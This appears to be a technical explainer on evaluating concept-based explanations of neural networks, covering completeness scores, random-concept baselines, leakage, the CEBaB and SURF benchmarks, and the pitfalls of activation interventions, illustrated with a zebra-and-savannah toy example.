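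The main drawback is the extra computation, because one random set isn't enough. In Wang and Paschke's experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 4.0 percentage points with eight random phrases and 0.3 with 64, so small concept sets need more repetitions. The comparison also becomes uninformative as the number of concepts approaches d, because even an excellent set can't do much better than a random one.

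Comparing a linear decoder with a flexible one shows how much of the score depends on complicated rules. This comparison doesn't replace the random baseline, because all the results with random phrases came from linear predictors. A linear decoder can also miss legitimate combinations of concepts, as with negation in the film reviews. A sparse linear decoder is even stricter. When Wang and Paschke limited a post-hoc concept bottleneck model to about five concepts per class on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.9%.

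If the concepts have human labels, it also helps to train several heads on the true labels, starting with a linear one, as Parisini and colleagues advise. The best accuracy estimates how much the concepts' yes-or-no meanings can explain. On the bird dataset, it was 100% with all the concepts and 83.6% after the researchers removed some of them. A higher accuracy from graded scores on the reduced set would suggest leakage. The need for labels rules out this check for most automatically discovered concepts.

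Yes-or-no scores remove the information in the decimals, some of which may be legitimate. Lockhart and colleagues made another dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for points with label 0 and clear for points with label 1, so uncertainty about the concept was the best clue to the label. Graded scores gave an accuracy of 0.997, compared with 0.519 for yes-or-no scores.

Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with different neurons randomly switched off, was a partial solution. Each prediction was rounded to yes or no, and the average became the concept score. This raised accuracy to 0.952 on the dataset where uncertainty mattered, but left it at 0.497 on the original clusters, where the concept was useless. On a third dataset, where only some points were ambiguous, accuracy reached only 0.595. The method also requires many predictions per input and a network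 with dropout.

Rounding is a weaker control than it sounds for scores like those of Yeh and colleagues, because ten concepts at 49 positions still give 490 yes-or-no values per photograph. Using one value per concept for the whole photograph is stricter, but it discards where each concept appears.

Researchers can report all three controls together in a small table. The following numbers are invented for a set of 20 concepts.

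| Scores | Decoder | η, chosen concepts | η, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Flexible | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Graded | Linear | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no | Flexible | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Yes-or-no | Linear | 0.75 | 0.31 |

With five random sets, this table would require training 24 decoders instead of one. Random concepts account for most of the 0.95 score in the first row, so the 0.75 in the last row, where random concepts reach only 0.31, is better evidence that the concepts matter. The fall from 0.90 to 0.75 between the two linear decoders could come from leakage or from legitimate differences in degree, such as how striped an animal is. Asking people to rate the strength of each concept, instead of just its presence, would help distinguish the two.

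## Why a complete concept set may not be the one the network uses

A concept set can pass all of these controls and still describe a property the network doesn't use. Suppose a network classifies photographs, half of zebras and half of horses, without error. The chosen layer has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 for a zebra's shape and −1 for a horse's. The second, a₂, is 1 for a savannah background and −1 for a paddock. The head predicts "zebra" when a₁ is positive, whatever the value of a₂. But 95% of the zebras are on savannah, and 95% of the horses are in a paddock.

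Now take a concept set that contains only "savannah", with a₂ as its score. A decoder can output (a₂, a₂), which fills in the shape that usually goes with the background. The head then predicts "zebra" for every savannah photograph and is right 95% of the time, so

η = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.90

Replacing the savannah in a zebra photograph with a paddock changes the activations from (1, 1) to (1, −1), but the head still predicts "zebra" because the background doesn't affect any of its predictions.

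The high score comes from the decoder, which copies information about the background into the activation for shape, something the network itself never does. The set has one yes-or-no concept and the decoder is linear, so the score doesn't come from leakage or from many random directions.

The score also depends on the photographs. If background and shape match in a fraction p of them, where p is at least one half, the score η is 2p − 1. If all four combinations of animal and background were equally common, "savannah" would score 0, even though the network is the same.

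### Present but unused

The completeness score shows that information is present in the activations, not that the head uses it. Probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't say that a model "encodes" a concept until they know that the model uses it.

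Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) created a medical counterpart of the savannah example in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network to classify skin lesions, then tested it on images to which they had added an artificial microscope lens. No training image contained the lens, so the network could not have learned it as a sign of melanoma. Yet as they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's importance as measured by a linear probe also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes. The lens also scored high with two kinds of concept vector.

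The researchers' own method divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and allows for correlations between them. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the lens. The lens appeared in early layers because it was visible in the images, but the network filtered it out later. A second network, trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, kept it through to the output. The researchers didn't calculate completeness scores, but a decoder could use the same correlation, especially at an early layer.

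Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested separately whether information is present in a vision transformer and whether the network uses it. This kind of network keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of an image, and a summary token that it uses to make its prediction. Their network counted from one to ten black shapes and was always right. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy. Yet when the researchers replaced that token with one from an image with a different count, the prediction didn't change.

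They also found the reverse. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the objects' tokens, but replacing one of these tokens could change the prediction from 1 to 2. The researchers suggest that the network was still using the tokens there and had stopped by the final layers. They studied one network on artificial images, so the result doesn't show how common such mismatches are. But it suggests how a completeness score could mislead here. Concept scores from the final object tokens would look nearly complete, because a decoder could copy the count into the summary token, even though the network had apparently stopped using those tokens.

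### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Measuring causal use directly requires knowing how the output changes when one concept changes and everything else stays the same. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) collected such comparisons for restaurant reviews. People rewrote 2,299 reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, given a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, an editor might change only the description of the lobster, calling it terrible. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts.

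The researchers trained four language networks to predict a review's overall rating. The effect of an edit is the difference between a network's class probabilities for the edited and the original text. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without access to the edited text.

The four aspects together had a completeness score above 0.9 for every network, but ConceptSHAP, which divides such a score among the concepts, estimated the effects badly. A simple matching baseline did better. It finds another review with the aspects that the edited text should have, and uses the difference between the network's outputs for that review and the original.

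The table gives the errors for ratings from one to five stars. The overall error is the distance between the estimated and actual changes in probability. The direction error ignores the size of the changes and is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

| Network | Overall error, ConceptSHAP | Overall error, matching | Overall error, random guess | Direction error, ConceptSHAP | Direction error, matching |
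|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 1.27 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

ConceptSHAP had a larger overall error than random guessing for all four networks. It estimated the size of the effects better than guessing did, but worse than matching. Abraham and colleagues also tested two-class and three-class ratings. Matching beat ConceptSHAP in all 36 comparisons across the networks, rating scales and error measures.

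However, the test put ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage. The original method divides accuracy over a whole dataset, but the test used a version adapted to divide the class probabilities for a single review. This version also didn't receive the direction of the edit, so it gave the same estimate for a review whether the edit made the food terrible or removed any mention of it, while the matching baseline used the direction. TCAV had the same limitation as ConceptSHAP, and its direction errors were also about 1.

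The handicap doesn't explain everything. Another method, INLP, removes a concept from the activations and measures how the output changes. INLP wasn't given the direction of the edit either, yet its direction error was as good as matching's on BERT (0.59) and RoBERTa (0.58). But on GPT-2 it was 1.00.

The high completeness scores are a little suspicious. Abraham and colleagues trained each concept vector to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. Knowing that a review mentions the food and the service shouldn't reveal much about whether it gave one star or five, yet the four concept scores recovered more than 90% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. This is likely because sentiment dominates the activations of a network trained to predict ratings, so almost any direction picks up some of it, which would be a form of leakage.

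Unlike the savannah, the four aspects affected the predictions. Changing the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change in noise raised it by 0.75. CEBaB is evidence that a high completeness score doesn't guarantee good estimates of how much each concept matters, but it isn't an example of a complete concept set that the network doesn't use.

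The restaurant reviews are short and cover only four aspects, and a person's edit only approximates what the reviewer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to write texts from an explicit causal model, in which changing one concept also changes any others that depend on it. Its three tasks included screening CVs and detecting diseases. Matching methods again did best overall, so their success isn't limited to restaurant reviews, but they still had plenty of room for improvement.

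### A check with random concepts

CEBaB tested the credits that ConceptSHAP assigns. Kumar and Ahuja instead tested the completeness measure, along with other measures of output agreement. They propose three criteria for a good measure:

- The function that turns an explanation into an output should be as simple as possible, because a reader has to make the same step mentally.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance of each concept.
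- The comparison should cover all the classes, not just the predicted or correct one.

The completeness score does badly by these criteria because it uses a two-layer decoder, does not account for the importance of the concepts, and measures only whether the top prediction is correct.

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), calculates each class score as a weighted sum:

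class score = Σ importance of concept × concept score

This requires no training. SURF then compares these class scores, and the probabilities they produce, with the network's. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

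The comparison of the measures used an image classifier with 101 classes and three explanations of known quality. The first used the weights of the network's own final layer as concept vectors, which makes it a perfect explanation. The second kept these vectors but replaced their importances with random numbers. The third was completely random. A good measure should give the first the best result and the third the worst. The table shows how often each measure's output had the same top class as the network.

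| Measure | Network's own weights | Own weights, random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder, as in the completeness score | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Only SURF responded to the random importances. The top class hardly changed, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. The learned decoder showed far better agreement for random concepts than for the network's own weights, which is the reverse of the correct order.

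The calculation behind this result differed from the one Yeh and colleagues define, so the result is weaker evidence against the completeness score than it appears. Kumar and Ahuja explain in the appendix that each class had a single concept. For each class, the decoder received only that concept's score and rebuilt a set of activations, which the head used for that class alone. Yeh and colleagues' decoder receives all the concept scores together. With all 101 concept scores, an ideal decoder could restore every class score exactly if the weight vectors are linearly independent, so the network's own weights would have a true completeness of at least 1.

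An ideal decoder would recover each class's score even if it received only that class's concept score. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0), both of length 5. An input with activations (1, 2) has class scores of 11 and 5, and dividing these by the vectors' length gives concept scores of 2.2 and 1. A decoder can multiply either concept score by (1, 0.5), which gives activations of (2.2, 1.1) for the first class and (1, 0.5) for the second. From these, the head computes the original class scores of 11 and 5. The same decoder works for every input. Such a decoder almost certainly exists for 101 classes too, since the layer has about 2,000 activations.

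The 9.0% is therefore the result of a training failure, possibly caused by the high initial learning rate of 0.1. It shows a problem with the estimate rather than the definition, but this is still serious in practice because researchers only ever have the estimate.

The 97.6% for random concepts is harder to dismiss, because the original definition would probably give them a high score too. A decoder with all 101 random scores would have at least as much information. The high score would be correct as a measure of information, since random directions can preserve a great deal of it. The check relies on random concepts scoring badly, which is reasonable to expect from a measure of explanation quality but not from a measure of how much information the concepts contain.

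### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare several concept-finding methods, with five concepts per class. The results below are for the same image classifier. The rank correlation measures how well the explanation reproduces the order of all 101 classes, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
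| Multi-dimensional concept discovery | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |

ICE almost always predicted the same class as the network, but its probabilities were very different. If the network gave the top class a probability of 0.95, an error of 0.628 could mean that ICE's concepts gave it only 0.32. Some of this error may come from class scores on the wrong scale, which would change the probabilities without changing the top class. But scale doesn't affect the rank correlation, which was also poor.

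The errors arise partly because ICE and CRAFT fit each class's concepts only to images of that class, while SURF applies them to every image. As the number of concepts grew, only multi-dimensional concept discovery and a variant of it improved steadily, and both eventually levelled off.

ConceptSHAP's result is weak evidence about completeness, because the method finds one set of concepts for all the classes. Kumar and Ahuja used it to find 100 concepts, gave each class the five with the largest credits for that class, and used those credits as the importances. But the credits are shares of accuracy, so there is no reason to expect a sum weighted by them to match the network's class scores. The 100 concepts together could be quite complete and still do badly on this test.

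SURF also has two limitations. It works only at the final layer, where a weighted sum can represent the head exactly, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. It also measures output agreement rather than causal use. In the savannah example, an explanation that used "savannah" as evidence for zebras and "paddock" as evidence for horses would match 95% of the network's predictions. If the network and the explanation were both nearly certain of every prediction, the probability error would be about 0.05, lower than for any method in the table. A simple surrogate is easier to follow, but it can't show that the head ignores the concept.

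### The case for the completeness score

Yeh and colleagues argue that keeping the head fixed ties the completeness score to the network they want to explain. The savannah example shows the limits of this argument, since the head was fixed there too. Tying the score to the network would also require a much more restricted decoder. If the decoder could only multiply the concept score by the concept vector, it would output (0, a₂), the head would receive no information about shape, and η would be 0.

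This restriction works only if the concept vector represents only the background. Principal component analysis of the same photographs would find the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes background and shape. The photographs that score highest along this direction would all show zebras on savannah, so a person could easily name it "savannah". Its η would still be at least 0.90 with the restricted decoder, although only the shape part affects the prediction.

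Yeh and colleagues' experiment with film reviews is better evidence of causal use. For each of their four concepts, they randomly picked five of the 500 ten-word stretches nearest to the concept and added them to the end of every test review. Without the additions, the network's average prediction was 0.516, where higher values are more positive.

| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP credit | Average prediction with added text | Change |
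|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Every change was in the expected direction, and the first was very large. The researchers intervened on the input and observed the resulting changes in the output, so the network clearly uses something in these stretches of text.

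It is less clear that the network uses the concepts themselves. Fifty extra words contain much more than one concept, and almost any sentiment classifier would respond to words such as "worst" and "awful", whichever concepts researchers had found in it. A useful control would be to add text that is just as negative but scores low on the concept. Adding random stretches of other reviews would show how much the extra length matters.

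The changes don't match the credits either. Concept 2 has the highest credit, but adding its text changed the prediction less than adding text for concept 1 or concept 4. The two can differ because the credits measure contributions to accuracy rather than causal effects.

### What interventions add

Interventions can also target the activations directly. Suppose a and b are the activations of two photographs and c is a concept vector of length 1. An experimenter can give the first photograph the second one's concept score by calculating

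a′ = a − (a · c)c + (b · c)c

and passing a′ to the head. In the savannah example, take a zebra on savannah, (1, 1), and a horse in a paddock, (−1, −1). Swapping the background gives (1, −1), and the head still predicts "zebra". Swapping the shape gives (−1, 1), and the prediction changes to "horse".

A similar swap can test a whole concept set. The experimenter keeps the part of the activations that lies in the span of the concept vectors, replaces the rest with values from a randomly chosen photograph, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The prediction always stays the same if the set contains only "zebra-shaped", but it does so only half the time, the chance rate, if the set contains only "savannah", because the shape then comes from the other photograph. Unlike the completeness score, this test has no trained decoder that could copy information from one activation to another.

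Researchers can also remove a concept instead of swapping it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions that represent a property in a language model, removed them, and measured how much the model's performance changed. INLP worked similarly in the restaurant test.

A network may be using a concept even if removing it doesn't change the prediction. Suppose a head predicts "zebra" when it detects either stripes or an upright mane. Removing the stripes from a typical zebra has no effect because the mane is still there, even though stripes alone would be enough for the prediction.

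Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this kind of conflict for explanations that select the important parts of an input. Sufficiency measures how well the selected parts preserve the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score for the prediction falls without them. The researchers prove that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. In the zebra example, an explanation can correctly claim that stripes are enough for the prediction, but not that the prediction needs them.

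### The trouble with deleting a concept

Removing a concept cleanly is difficult, partly because concept vectors can overlap. If "striped" is (1, 0) and "horse-shaped" is (0.6, 0.8), an input with activations (1, 1) scores 1 for "striped" and 1.4 for "horse-shaped". Removing the "striped" direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the "horse-shaped" score to 0.8. If the prediction changes, either concept could be responsible.

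The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The researchers also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

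A head's response to such activations can be misleading. Suppose that in a new set of photographs, all the zebras are on savannah and all the horses are in a paddock, so the only natural activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The head predicts "zebra" when the following score is positive:

a₁ − 3 × max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 1)

For both natural combinations, the second term is 0 and the score is a₁. Slightly changing the background activation has no effect either. But swapping the background of a zebra gives (1, −1), with a score of 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, and the prediction changes to "horse". An experimenter might conclude that the network identifies zebras by their background, but the swap has activated a part of the head that adds nothing to the score of any photograph in the set.

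Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. Other unnatural changes are harmless, such as those that affect only directions the rest of the network ignores. Whether a change does harm depends on the claim it is used to support. In the last example, the swap is misleading about how the network handles its usual photographs, but it correctly shows that the network would fail if a zebra ever produced the activations (1, −1).

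Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use. They point to earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Grant and colleagues instead try to repair interventions by adding a training penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the difference between altered and natural activations without making the intervention less accurate, though they describe it as only a first step.

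Editing the input, as in CEBaB, avoids much of the problem because the network computes all its activations from a plausible text. But this works only for concepts that people can recognise and change. If nobody can name a direction, researchers have to intervene on the activations, though they can at least check whether similar activations occur naturally. In the original savannah example, 5% of the zebras stand in a paddock, so an experimenter can compare the head's response to the swapped activations with its response to real photographs of the same combination.
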